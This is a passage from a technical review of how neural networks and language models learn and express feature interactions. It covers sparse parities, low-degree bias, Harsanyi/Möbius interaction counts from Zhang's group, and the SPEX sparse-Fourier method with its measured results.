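- Some units then respond only when x₁ and x₂ are both +1. For these, A = (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/4, and the coefficient of {1,2,3} gives w₃ a push of 1/4.

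The network's output g does not interfere, because at each stage it depends only on features the network has already found. Irrelevant features receive no push at any stage.

If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the first step fails because all single-feature coefficients are zero and so provide no signal for increasing any weight. Random starting weights of size 1/√n provide a weak signal by making the unit's activity depend slightly on x₁x₂, with a coefficient of order 1/n. For a parity of k features, the signal is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). Averaging over m training examples leaves an error of about 1/√m, so detecting the signal in one step takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. With n = 100 features, that is 10,000 examples for a triple and 10^18 for a set of ten.

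This estimate is crude. It gives 64,000 examples for 4 bits out of 40, but Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers needed only 2,500, though they could reuse these over thousands of steps. But the trend with k is well established. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reviews proofs, under specific assumptions about the training method, that sparse parities become harder to learn as their degree rises.

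Abbe and colleagues prove that a class of networks can learn staircase functions in polynomial time when training adjusts the weights layer by layer. In experiments, standard residual networks trained by ordinary gradient descent also learned these functions. The proof does not cover every network, and researchers have shown that specially constructed networks of polynomial size can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including ones that do not need a staircase.

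The staircase property is one reason to expect the hierarchy that *ProxySPEX* relies on, in which large interactions come with interactions on their subsets. But the property is weaker than full hierarchy. In the example, only {1} and {1,2} appear out of the six smaller non-empty subsets of {1,2,3}, so a search that starts from single features and requires every subset to be large would miss the triple.

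### Inputs that never occur in training

Many functions often fit the same training data, and the one a network learns determines what it does on unfamiliar inputs. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe et al., 2023) proposes that networks learn the solution of lowest degree. More precisely, this solution is the minimum degree-profile interpolator, which fits the training data exactly while keeping the energy on the largest sets of variables as small as possible, then on the next largest, and so on.

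Suppose the true function is x₁x₂ but x₂ equals +1 in all the training data. Then x₁x₂ and x₁ agree on every training example, and the minimum-degree solution is x₁. This solution is wrong whenever x₂ is −1. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves more generally that the minimum-degree solution ignores every input that did not vary during training. If a solution used such an input, fixing that input at its training value would give another solution of lower degree.

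A bias towards low degree can make the learned function less sparse when the training data contain redundant evidence. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training and the target is x₁. Every function of the form a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ fits the data. The energy on single features is a² + (1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 1/2, so the minimum-degree solution uses both features. With ten identical copies of a feature, this solution gives each copy a weight of 1/10.

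The evidence for this bias in transformers is limited. According to Hahn and Rofin, the 2023 proofs cover two simplified types of network, and the evidence for transformers came from experiments on three example functions.

### Low-degree bias as a defect

If the true function contains high-order interactions, a preference for low-order ones makes the model less accurate. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023) therefore treat the preference as a defect and counteract it by adding a Walsh–Hadamard regulariser, a penalty on the network's Fourier coefficients, to the training objective. In a related approach, *Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces* (2022) interprets earlier studies as evidence that networks favour dense, low-frequency representations, and argues that sparsity has to be imposed explicitly.

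Such a penalty can encourage sparsity without favouring low degree. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute Fourier coefficients, it is the same for a parity of ten features with coefficient 1 as for a single feature with coefficient 1. Ten single features with coefficients of 1/√10 have the same total energy, but their penalty is 3.2 times as large. A practical regulariser for large n cannot compute every coefficient, so it must use sums over groups of them or use samples.

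The bias is also a drawback when inputs are noisy. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trains transformers on corrupted inputs paired with the correct outputs for the uncorrupted ones, to test whether they recover the original function. Suppose that function is an AND of three features, and each feature has a one-half chance of being replaced by a coin toss. Even if all three corrupted features are +1, the chance that all three originals were +1 is only 0.75³, or 42 per cent. The best prediction from corrupted inputs is therefore always "no", which has zero sensitivity, so a model can minimise its error on the corrupted data without learning the AND.

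Across 3,200 randomly generated functions of a few bits, transformers tended to do worse when there was a larger gap between the sensitivity of the true function and that of the best predictor for noisy inputs. They still learned several standard functions reliably. Parity need not have such a gap, because noise shrinks its single coefficient without changing the sign of the best prediction.

### Learning parity with and without intermediate steps

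Trained networks can still learn high-degree functions such as parity, although the bias makes these functions harder to learn. LSTMs learned the parity of all 40 bits, and both architectures learned full parity up to 20 bits. Hahn and Rofin report 39 training runs in which a transformer learned the parity of 25 bits. The error stayed high for a long time and then fell suddenly. At the same moment, the model became much more sensitive to changes in its weights, as their theory predicts.

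Intermediate steps remove most of the difficulty of computing parity. The model can write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, instead of giving the answer at once. Each new value is the product of the previous value and one more bit, so each step has degree 2 regardless of input length. Hahn and Rofin prove that each step's sensitivity stays bounded for this and similar step-by-step computations. Transformers trained this way remained robust to weight noise on inputs of about 300 bits.

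Several recent papers turn this observation into learning guarantees. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all bits when the model writes out its steps, and a much less favourable one when it does not. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies the harder case where the relevant bits are unknown. Each step in the training data adds one of these bits, so successive steps reveal the full set. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) analyses models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and builds parity by multiplying two earlier values at a time.

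*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies parities of k unknown bits out of n, where k grows in proportion to n. In the paper's setting, no iterative learner can do better than guessing with a polynomial number of examples and queries unless the intermediate steps are supervised. When they are supervised in log₂ k stages, a transformer with log₂ k layers learns the function almost perfectly (six stages and six layers are enough for 64 relevant bits). The guarantee requires more than n² examples per stage, or over 10,000 for 100 input bits.

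For a model that writes out intermediate steps, the measured degree depends on whether the value function keeps those steps fixed or regenerates them. Suppose a model finds the parity of 100 bits step by step, and the analyst masks bits in the prompt but leaves the model's original steps in place. The final answer then depends on the last written step and the last bit, so the measured interactions are low-order. If the model instead writes new steps for every mask, the answer depends on all 100 bits jointly.

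### From all inputs to the masks of one input

The theorems and controlled experiments concern a function over all binary inputs, usually learned from uniformly random examples. Interaction discovery examines a different function, the output of a trained model on masked versions of one natural input.

If a model's output is exactly a sum of terms that each involve at most five word positions, then masking the words of any prompt also gives a function of degree at most five. The same does not follow if the degree limit holds only approximately. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000^100 texts of 100 words, and masking one text reaches only 2^100 of them, a share of about 10^(−440). A model could therefore be almost perfectly low-degree on average over all texts and still have large interactions under masking in every prompt an analyst would ever examine.

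Natural training data are also very different from random bits. In text, words are redundant and some combinations never occur. A heavily masked prompt may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's behaviour depends on how it extrapolates. The minimum-degree results suggest that extrapolation may favour small interactions, but the proofs do not cover language models or placeholders for missing words.

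The direct evidence from natural text is mixed. On two collections of film reviews, SST and IMDB, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that both transformers and LSTMs learned increasingly sensitive functions during training, as they had on binary strings. But transformers did not consistently end up with lower sensitivity than LSTMs, which Bhattamishra and colleagues list as a negative result for their hypothesis.

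The choice of measure adds to the uncertainty. Vasudeva and colleagues (2024) also use average sensitivity to study the simplicity of trained models. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* argues that this measure fails to capture how simple large language models are in practice, and reports that the first and last tokens of an input consistently have the most influence. An average over positions hides such differences, so two models can have the same average sensitivity on a prompt even if one depends weakly on every word and the other depends strongly on only two.

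## Measuring every interaction among about ten features

Ten features have only 1,024 masks, so an analyst can run a model on every one and compute all the coefficients without assuming sparsity or low degree. Most such measurements come from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has published more than twenty papers on Möbius coefficients under the name "Harsanyi interactions". The group argues that a well-trained network's output on any input comes from a few of these interactions.

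### From a sentence to a count

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, measured three language models: OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. They used 1,000 texts from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and treated each one as follows:

1. They cut the text off after 30 words or slightly more, just before a word with a meaning of its own. This is the target word.
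2. They used ten meaningful words in the text as features. All the other words stayed in place in every mask.
3. They ran the model on all 1,024 masks and recorded the log-odds of the target word, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability.
4. They computed the Möbius coefficients, after correcting the outputs for small irregularities.
5. They called an interaction salient if its absolute value exceeded 5 per cent of the largest one.

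The average sentence had about 29 salient interactions in OPT-1.3B, 51 in LLaMA-7B and 30 in Aquila-7B, which is 3 to 5 per cent of the 1,023 non-empty sets. The count varied widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52, nearly twice the mean, so some sentences must have had far more salient interactions than average.

The group found similar patterns in image classifiers and in networks for tabular data and three-dimensional object recognition. For these inputs, the features were often hand-annotated parts, such as a motorbike's seat, light and front wheel. In images of handwritten digits, enlarging the regions from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels made no clear difference to the sparsity.

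### Fitting ANDs and ORs

In most of its work the group uses the combined family of ANDs and ORs introduced earlier. With the output on each mask divided into f = f_and + f_or, the coefficients are:

I_and(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) · f_and(S), summing over the subsets S of T

I_or(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) · f_or(all features except S), summing over the subsets S of T

The OR formula is the AND formula with "kept" and "masked" exchanged and the sign reversed. Each mask's value starts out split equally between the AND and OR parts. An optimiser then adjusts the split separately for each of the 1,024 masks until the sum of the absolute values of all coefficients stops falling. According to *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the optimisation usually takes 30 to 60 seconds per prompt, in addition to the 1,024 model calls.

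The minimisation produces some of the reported sparsity by itself. Leaving out the constant, there are 2,046 AND and OR terms but only 1,023 outputs to match, so the minimisation has a solution with at most 1,023 non-zero terms for any function, even a table of random numbers. About half of the zeros are therefore not evidence about the network. But the group usually finds fewer than 100 salient terms, far below 1,023, so the choice of split alone does not explain the result.

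The minimisation also leaves some interactions undetermined. Suppose the output is the sum of two features, x₁ + x₂, with no interaction. It also equals the AND of the two features plus their OR. Both descriptions give 2 if the mask keeps both features and 1 if it keeps only one. The absolute coefficients add up to 2 in both descriptions, and no description can have a smaller sum, because the terms must add up to 2 on the intact input. The optimiser may therefore return two single features, two pair terms or a mixture.

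The correction for irregularities can affect the count more than the split does. Ren and colleagues let each output shift by up to 4 per cent of the total change, which is the difference between the outputs on the intact and the fully masked input. They use an optimiser to find the shifts that make the coefficients smallest. Some correction is necessary, because noise grows with set size in the Möbius basis. If a model adds one unit for each of ten features, and each output has an independent random error of typical size 0.01, nearly 400 interactions would exceed the 5 per cent threshold without a correction, although the model has only ten real effects.

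But with a tolerance of 4 per cent, the optimiser can also erase any real interaction worth less than 4 per cent of the total change. Ren and colleagues fitted only ANDs for the counts of 29 to 51, but they kept this correction.

### Measurements from 2026

In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (August 2026), Zhang, Ren and Lou make the tolerance part of the definition. They look for the AND and OR coefficients that reproduce all outputs to within an error ε with the smallest sum of absolute values. They set ε to 2 per cent of the average total change and count an interaction as salient if it exceeds ε.

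They applied this to four image classifiers, a network for three-dimensional objects and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5, Phi-4 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models. Sparsity was about the same in larger models, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that it is not a by-product of model size. Even the largest of these language models is small by current standards.

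The measurements use different tolerances and thresholds, so their counts are not directly comparable:

| Work | Possible terms | Permitted error on each mask | Salience threshold | Salient terms per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 1,023 ANDs | 4% of the input's total change | 5% of the largest effect | 29 to 51 |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 2,048 ANDs and ORs | 2% of the average total change | Same as the permitted error | 10.2 to 79.1 |
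| Lou and colleagues | About 2,048 ANDs and ORs | 1% of the input's total change | A fixed cut-off after ranking by size | 50 to 150 |

The highest counts come with the smallest tolerance. We would expect this if a looser fit removes small interactions, but the models and prompts also differ. Lou and colleagues used only 20 prompts from each of two datasets and describe their analysis as exploratory.

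The group's main evidence that the interactions are faithful to the model is that they match its output on all masks. With every coefficient included, an exact match is mathematically guaranteed for any function, so it provides no evidence about networks. The informative test keeps only a few terms. When Zhang and colleagues kept the 100 largest interactions and added a constant, the surrogate reached an R² of 0.997, varying by 0.002 across models.

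This is strong evidence that about 5 per cent of the terms are enough for ten chosen features, but weaker evidence that assuming sparsity helps beyond assuming low degree. Ten features have only 55 single-feature and pair terms, so a surrogate with 100 terms can include all of them and 45 larger sets. The R² of a surrogate with these 55 terms alone would show how much the selection of terms matters. The intact input also has only 1/1,024 of the weight in R², so a high R² could hide a large error there.

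*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 50 open models and multiple-choice questions. The features were the words of the question and answer options, and the surrounding formatting stayed fixed. The largest 3 or 5 per cent of the interactions closely matched the models' outputs on all masks.

### The argument for sparsity

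Ren and colleagues also tried to prove that networks must have few salient interactions. Let u(m) be the average output over all masks that keep exactly m of the n features, minus the output on the fully masked input. Their proof makes three assumptions:

- **Limited order:** no interaction has more than M features, where M is smaller than n.
- **Monotonicity:** u(m) never falls as m increases.
- **Gradual loss:** for some constant p, keeping m′ features instead of a larger number m leaves at least a share (m′/m)^p of the average output, so u(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · u(m).

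Half of the features must give at least half of the average output if p is 1, and at least 35 per cent of it if p is 1.5.

Let A(k) be the sum of all Möbius coefficients for sets of k features, with their signs. A random mask that keeps m features contains a given set of size k with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The average output is therefore

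u(m) = Σ [C(m,k)/C(n,k)] · A(k), summing over k from 1 to M.

Each value of m gives one linear equation in the unknown sums A(1), …, A(M), and together these equations determine all the sums. Monotonicity and gradual loss keep u(m) between 0 and m^p · u(1). From this, Ren and colleagues derive that A(k) is of order n^(p+δ) · u(1), where δ is a correction that depends on the network.

The last step turns this sum into a count. Let τ be the salience threshold, and let η(k) be the ratio of A(k) to the sum of the absolute coefficients for sets of size k. It is 1 or −1 if all those coefficients have the same sign and close to 0 if the positive and negative ones cancel. The sum of the absolute coefficients is |A(k)|/|η(k)|, and each salient interaction adds at least τ to it, so

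number of salient interactions of size k ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|).

Ren and colleagues checked the assumptions and the bound on the three language models, with n = 10 and M = 9:

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with monotone average output | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Salient interactions in these sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Salient interactions in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
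| Upper bound on the number of salient interactions | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The measured values of p for the language models were about 0.9 to 1.5. A small network trained on the parity of ten digits had values from 9.9 to 19.7, so this measurement can distinguish a function that depends on all its inputs jointly from the language models' behaviour.

The high share of monotone sentences partly reflects how Ren and colleagues chose sentences. They discarded those in which the ten words together raised the target's log-odds by less than a threshold of 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. An average output that ends well above its starting point is more likely to rise at every step. They also discarded sentences for which the model predicted a function word such as "the".

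### Functions that meet the assumptions without being sparse

For M = 9 and n = 10, the limit on order excludes only one of the 1,023 sets, the set of all ten features. The other two assumptions do not make up for this. Suppose the output is 1 if the mask keeps at least one of nine particular features and 0 otherwise, while the tenth feature has no effect. This function meets all three assumptions:

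- Its largest interaction has nine features.
- Its average output is 0.9 when the mask keeps one feature and 1 when it keeps two or more, so it never falls.
- Gradual loss holds for any p above about 0.16, which includes the measured range.

But this function is an OR, and in the Möbius basis it has 511 coefficients, all equal to 1 or −1, so half of all sets are salient. Coefficients for sets of the same size all have the same sign, so cancellation is not the cause. The theorem still covers this example because of the correction δ. For sets of four or five features, A(k) is 140 times u(1), so p + δ exceeds 2 even though p could be as low as 0.16. Ren and colleagues treat large ORs as an exception because they exceed the limit on order, but an OR of nine features is within that limit when M is 9.

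The argument is more useful if M stays fixed while n grows. The average output u(m) is then a polynomial in m of degree at most M, and it must stay between 0 and n^p · u(1) at n + 1 evenly spaced points. A polynomial of fixed degree cannot vary much between so many points, so each sum A(k) is at most n^p · u(1) times a constant that doesn't depend on n but grows quickly with M. This version of the proof assumes low degree to derive sparsity, so it isn't evidence for low degree.

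Even then, the argument can fail if interactions cancel. Ten features form 252 sets of five. Suppose we add 1 to any function's coefficients for 126 of these sets and subtract 1 from its coefficients for the other 126. The sum A(5) does not change, and neither do u(1), …, u(n), the average outputs for each number of kept features. The assumptions concern only these averages, so monotonicity and gradual loss still hold if they held before, but there can now be up to 252 more salient interactions. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes much larger when positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

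Comparing the counts with the bounds adds no support, because the number of coefficients above τ can never exceed the sum of the absolute coefficients divided by τ, which is the bound. Calculating the bound also requires η(k), which an analyst can get only by already knowing all the coefficients.

The sentences without a monotone average had about 47 to 119 per cent more salient interactions than the others, but even 80 interactions are only 8 per cent of the possible sets. Sparsity in these models therefore does not require monotonicity. Whatever keeps the count low in these sentences may also keep it low in the others.

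### The revised criteria

In the 2026 version of the argument, Zhang and colleagues drop the limit on interaction order and require monotonicity and smoothness. Smoothness means that successive gains in average output from keeping one more feature differ by at most C/n, for some constant C. The OR of nine features is no longer a counterexample to sparsity, because the permitted terms now include ORs and a single OR term describes it completely.

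Zhang and colleagues scale the output so that it starts at 0 on the fully masked input and stays below 1 on the intact one. For a given series of average outputs, they find the smallest possible value of Σ |A_and(k)| + |A_or(k)| that reproduces the averages to within ε. If W is this value, the bound on the number of salient interactions is

U = W / (η · ε),

where η again measures how far positive and negative effects fail to cancel. To see how large W can get, they draw 10,000 series at random for each combination of n, C and ε and report the 95th percentile. This describes typical series that meet the criteria, not the worst case.

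They measured η rather than deriving it from the criteria. It averaged 0.376 for language models and exceeded 0.1 in 96.6 per cent of their samples. For image classifiers, it averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 in 86.9 per cent of samples. W cannot be much smaller than the output on the intact input, because the terms must add up to that output. If the intact output is close to 1, ε is 0.02 and η is the language-model average, U is therefore at least about 130, and often higher. A limit of about 130 is far below the 2,048 possible terms, although the measured counts are lower still.

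Zhang and colleagues report that most samples meet the two criteria. But the example of the 252 sets of five applies here too, because these criteria also depend only on averages. They limit the net effect at each set size, and only the measured values of η rule out many interactions that cancel. The argument thus reduces the empirical fact that there are few salient interactions to another empirical fact, that their effects mostly do not cancel.

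### What the salience threshold leaves out

A relative threshold does not make every function look sparse. If the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers, roughly 650 of the 1,023 Möbius coefficients would exceed 5 per cent of the largest, far more than the counts of 29 to 51.

Interactions below the threshold can still be important together. Suppose one interaction has an effect of 10 and 900 others have an effect of 0.4 each. Only the first exceeds the threshold of 0.5, but the others add a total of 360 to the output on the intact input. A count of salient interactions therefore needs a separate measure of how well those interactions reproduce the output, such as the R² of 0.997 for the top 100 terms.

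Ren and colleagues defend the threshold by arguing that most coefficients below it are exactly zero. A Möbius coefficient adds and subtracts up to 1,024 outputs, and they consider it unrealistic for training to make such a sum tiny but not zero. Their own plots do not fit this argument well. They describe the strengths below the threshold as falling roughly exponentially, but a network with only zero and large coefficients would show a sudden drop. The noise correction also makes it hard to tell whether a zero comes from the network or from the fit.

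Qin and colleagues used a threshold of 10 per cent and repeated the analysis with values from 5 to 20 per cent to see how much the choice affected their results. The ranking of the 50 models by how much their interactions changed between prompts stayed nearly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.99. This supports comparisons between models, but the number of salient interactions per input still depends on the threshold.

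### Whether the same interactions recur

The group treats transfer across inputs or models as evidence that salient interactions are real, because artefacts of the fit would be unlikely to recur. Zhang and colleagues divided the face in each of 50 photographs of people wearing glasses into nine parts and listed the 100 interactions that were most often salient. On average, this list covered 83.0 per cent of the salient interactions in a photograph. For 100 motorbikes with nine parts each, the figure was 68.7 per cent.

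Low degree alone could produce much of this overlap. Nine features give 9 singles and 36 pairs, which make only 90 terms even if we count an AND and an OR for each. A list of 100 can hold all of them, so any two models or inputs dominated by single features and pairs would overlap considerably.

Lou and colleagues compared pairs of language models on the same prompt and the same predicted word. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models with the same sign. For each prediction, 2 to 22 interactions were shared and 58 to 78 were not. If each model had 80 salient interactions at random positions among the 2,046 possible ones, about three would coincide, and one or two of those would also agree in sign. Sharing 2 interactions is therefore close to chance, and sharing 22 is well above it.

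The shared interactions were stronger and involved fewer words. Among newer models, they accounted for 61 to 77 per cent of the prediction score, measured by net contributions. The many interactions specific to one model largely cancelled each other, and Lou and colleagues interpret them as noise. If they are right, most of the salient interactions are not meaningful patterns, even though they passed the threshold. The cancellation also shows that the problem that weakens the theoretical bounds occurs in language models.

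Larger interactions recur less often across separately trained networks. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset and measured how much of the first copy's interaction effects also appeared in the second. The share was over 70 per cent for single features but about 33 per cent for sets of six. Early in training, the effects of small sets grew while those of medium and large sets shrank. The larger interactions then grew again as the network began to overfit. A strict limit on interaction order therefore does not describe fully trained networks, which contain large interactions.

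The results of Qin and colleagues most seriously challenge the view that the interactions are a model's stable reasoning patterns. They presented the same question in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. When changing the format changed the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign. Another 43 to 47 per cent kept their sign but more than doubled or fell to less than half their size, and only 3 to 7 per cent stayed similar. Even when the answer stayed the same, most salient interactions changed substantially.

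The sensitivity score divides the difference between an interaction's two effects by the average of their absolute values. It is 0 if the effects are identical and 2 if their signs differ. The most stable of the 50 models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27. It would have scored the same if every interaction had kept its sign but changed by a factor of about 4.5. Larger models scored better than smaller ones in the same series, and small interactions were more stable than large ones.

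Qin and colleagues conclude that models process equivalent prompts in different ways, but the extraction may add to the instability. As with x₁ + x₂, different combinations of ANDs and ORs can fit equally well, so a slight change in the outputs could lead the optimiser to a different combination. Noise in the Möbius basis would also affect the large interactions most. Whether the instability comes from the model or the extraction, a short list of interactions can match a model closely for one prompt but poorly predict what it does when the format changes.

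### The choice of ten features

A text of 30 words has about a billion masks, and the 1,024 that the group runs all keep the other twenty words in place. Each measured coefficient therefore combines many others. If B is the set of background words, then the coefficient measured for a set T of chosen words is

Σ I(T ∪ U), summing over all subsets U of B,

where I is the Möbius coefficient for the full text. With twenty background words, this sum has more than a million terms. An AND of two chosen words and ten background words has twelve features, but the measurement shows it as a pair. Fixing the background can only lower the degree of a function, never raise it, so low degree among ten words does not imply low degree for the whole text.

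Zhang and colleagues also selected which features to measure, picking meaningful phrases from each prompt by hand. For image classifiers, they divided an early layer into 25 blocks and chose the ten with the highest average activation, leaving the other 15 visible. To check monotonicity and smoothness, they instead merged the 25 blocks into 13 features that covered the whole image, which required 8,192 masks.

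Measurements with ten features also cannot show how the number of interactions grows with the length of the input. A model with n^1.5 salient interactions among n features would have about 32 for ten features and 1,000 for a hundred. A model with 2^(n/2) would also have 32 for ten features, but about 10^15 for a hundred. The counts from Zhang's group are compatible with both growth rates.

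## Measuring interactions among hundreds of features

With 100 features, nobody can run a model on every mask, so measurements at this scale come from surrogates fitted to a few thousand or a few tens of thousands of masks. The fitting methods assume sparsity and low degree. A surrogate that predicts the model's output well on new masks supports both assumptions. A poor prediction is harder to interpret, because the model could violate the assumptions or the method could have failed to find a good surrogate. Most of the data come from SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods developed by the Berkeley group.

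### How SPEX sorts coefficients into bins

SPEX adapts a sparse Fourier algorithm from signal processing, which in its original form failed on every problem that Kang and colleagues tried. It starts by giving each feature a random label of b bits. Each set of features gets a label too, which is the sum of its members' labels without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0 in every position. Suppose there are four features, b is 2, and the labels of features 1 to 4 are 01, 10, 11 and 01. The 16 possible sets then share four labels:

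| Label | Sets with this label |
|---|---|
| 00 | ∅, {1,4}, {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} |
| 01 | {1}, {4}, {2,3}, {1,2,3,4} |
| 10 | {2}, {1,3}, {3,4}, {1,2,4} |
| 11 | {3}, {1,2}, {2,4}, {1,3,4} |

SPEX then runs the model on 2^b masks, one for each string of b bits. The mask for a string keeps a feature if there is an odd number of positions where the string and the feature's label both have a 1. In the example, the first mask keeps nothing and the others keep features {1,3,4}, {2,3} and {1,2,4}.

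On these masks, all sets with the same label have the same parity function, so they cannot be told apart from the outputs. For example, the parity of {1} and the parity of {2,3} are both +1 on the first and third masks and −1 on the other two. A Fourier transform of the 2^b outputs gives one number per label, called a bin, which is the sum of the coefficients of all sets with that label. For 100 features and b = 8, there are 256 bins, and each is the sum of about 5 × 10^27 coefficients.

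### How a set is identified from sign changes

Suppose {2,3} has the only large coefficient in bin 01. To identify the set, we can run the four masks again with feature 2 reversed, so that masks that kept it now hide it and vice versa. This changes the sign of F(T) for every set T that contains feature 2, so the bin's value changes sign. Reversing feature 3 also changes the sign, but reversing feature 1 or 4 does not, so we know the set is {2,3}.

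Reversing one feature at a time would take 1,000 repetitions for 1,000 features. SPEX instead reverses groups of features, and the sign changes only if the set contains an odd number of the group's members. It takes the groups from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. For n features, it uses roughly t·log₂ n groups, where the parameter t limits the size of the sets. For 1,000 features and t = 5, SPEX uses 55 groups. This is close to the minimum of 43 yes/no answers needed to single out one of the 8.3 trillion sets of up to five features.

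The full procedure, with the settings that Kang and colleagues used, is:

1. Draw three independent sets of random 8-bit labels, which gives 3 × 256 = 768 bins.
2. For each set of labels, run the model on the 256 masks, then run it again with each group of features reversed.
3. In each bin, read the sign changes and decode them into a set. If this fails, try again with the least certain signs reversed.
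4. Accept the set only if its label matches the bin and its sign pattern correlates strongly with the bin's values.
5. Estimate the coefficient, subtract it from the three bins that contain it, and return to step 3 until no bin yields another set.

Subtracting one large coefficient can leave another alone in its bin, as in the group's 2024 algorithm for Möbius coefficients. SPEX makes 768 × (g + 1) model calls, where g is the number of groups, or 31,488 calls for 100 features and 43,008 for 1,000. The Goldreich–Levin search would need hundreds of millions of calls for 100 features under the standard guarantees, but SPEX has no comparable guarantee. Kang and colleagues left its theoretical analysis to future work.

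### What SPEX can detect

Sparsity matters because each large coefficient needs a bin to itself. If there are 100 large coefficients, each has a 68 per cent chance of being alone in its bin for one set of labels, and a 97 per cent chance for at least one of the three sets. With 1,000 large coefficients, these chances fall to 2 and 6 per cent. In an idealised case where all the other coefficients are zero, subtraction eventually uncovers nearly all of the large coefficients if there are fewer than about 630, but stalls if there are more.

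In a real model the other coefficients are not zero, so they add background to every bin. If 30 per cent of the variance is still unexplained, each bin contains background equal to about 0.12 per cent of the variance, which can hide a coefficient with less energy. Three hundred interactions with 0.1 per cent each would account for all of the unexplained 30 per cent, yet SPEX would probably find few of them. Raising b by one halves the background in each bin but doubles the number of model calls.

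Low degree matters because of the code SPEX uses. Its decoder recovers a set of features if the set's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With t = 5, it can tolerate three wrong signs for a pair but none for a set of five, and it never returns a set of six or more. Kang and colleagues chose this value because they found that most interactions have fewer than five members. SPEX's output cannot confirm that choice, since the decoder recovers small sets more easily and cannot return large ones.

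### Energy by order on short inputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets:

- **Sentiment:** 160 film reviews, in eight groups of 20 by length. The model is DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to classify reviews. The features are words.
- **HotpotQA:** 100 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 8-bit weights, and the features are the sentences of the articles.
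- **DROP:** 100 questions that require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph. The model is the same as for HotpotQA, and the features are words.

For short inputs, they also fitted Faith-Banzhaf surrogates, which contain every set up to a maximum order. As shown earlier with Parseval's identity, the best surrogate of this kind has an R² equal to the share of energy on the sets it contains. The increase from one maximum order to the next therefore estimates the energy at that order. For inputs of 8 to 15 features, the averages were:

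| Maximum order | Sentiment: R² | Sentiment: increase | HotpotQA: R² | HotpotQA: increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.07 |

These are estimates because Kang and colleagues fitted the surrogates by regression on sampled masks, which tends to lower R² on new masks. The effect should be small here, since 15 features form 1,941 sets of up to four and there were about eleven times as many training masks. For HotpotQA, the true values might be one or two points higher.

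Sentiment is clearly low-degree in this range, with an average degree of about 1.2. For HotpotQA, sets of five or more sentences hold about 16 per cent of the energy, so the average degree is at least about 2.4. Sets of four or more hold about 23 per cent, although Kang and colleagues infer a maximum degree of three for this dataset because people can answer every question from at most three sentences. The degree of the model's output can exceed the number of sentences a person needs. For example, several sentences may contain the same fact, and placeholders may disrupt the model in ways that depend on how many there are.

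The same inputs provide some of the best evidence that sparsity helps beyond low degree. On HotpotQA, SPEX reached an R² of 0.87 with an average of 108 terms. The surrogate with a term for every set of up to four sentences reached 0.84, using between 163 and 1,941 terms depending on how many sentences the input has.

The result for short reviews is weaker evidence of sparsity. SPEX reached an R² of 1.00, but it kept 37 per cent of all possible coefficients on average. A review of 11 words has only 2,048 masks, while SPEX's settings call for 16,128 model runs, so it can cover nearly all the masks and detect very small coefficients.

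### Results on longer inputs

In the table below, the linear fit is the Banzhaf surrogate, which has one term per feature. Kang and colleagues fitted all pairs of features only for the shorter inputs because of the computing time.

| Dataset | Features per input | Terms found by SPEX | R² of SPEX | R² of linear fit | R² with all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
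| | 16–31 | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| | 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| | 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 | |
| | 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 | |
| | 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 | |
| | 512–1,013 | 86 | 0.73 | 0.61 | |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | |
| DROP | 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| | 64–127 | 56 | 0.51 | 0.30 | |
| | 128–255 | 59 | 0.67 | 0.43 | |
| | 256–511 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 | |
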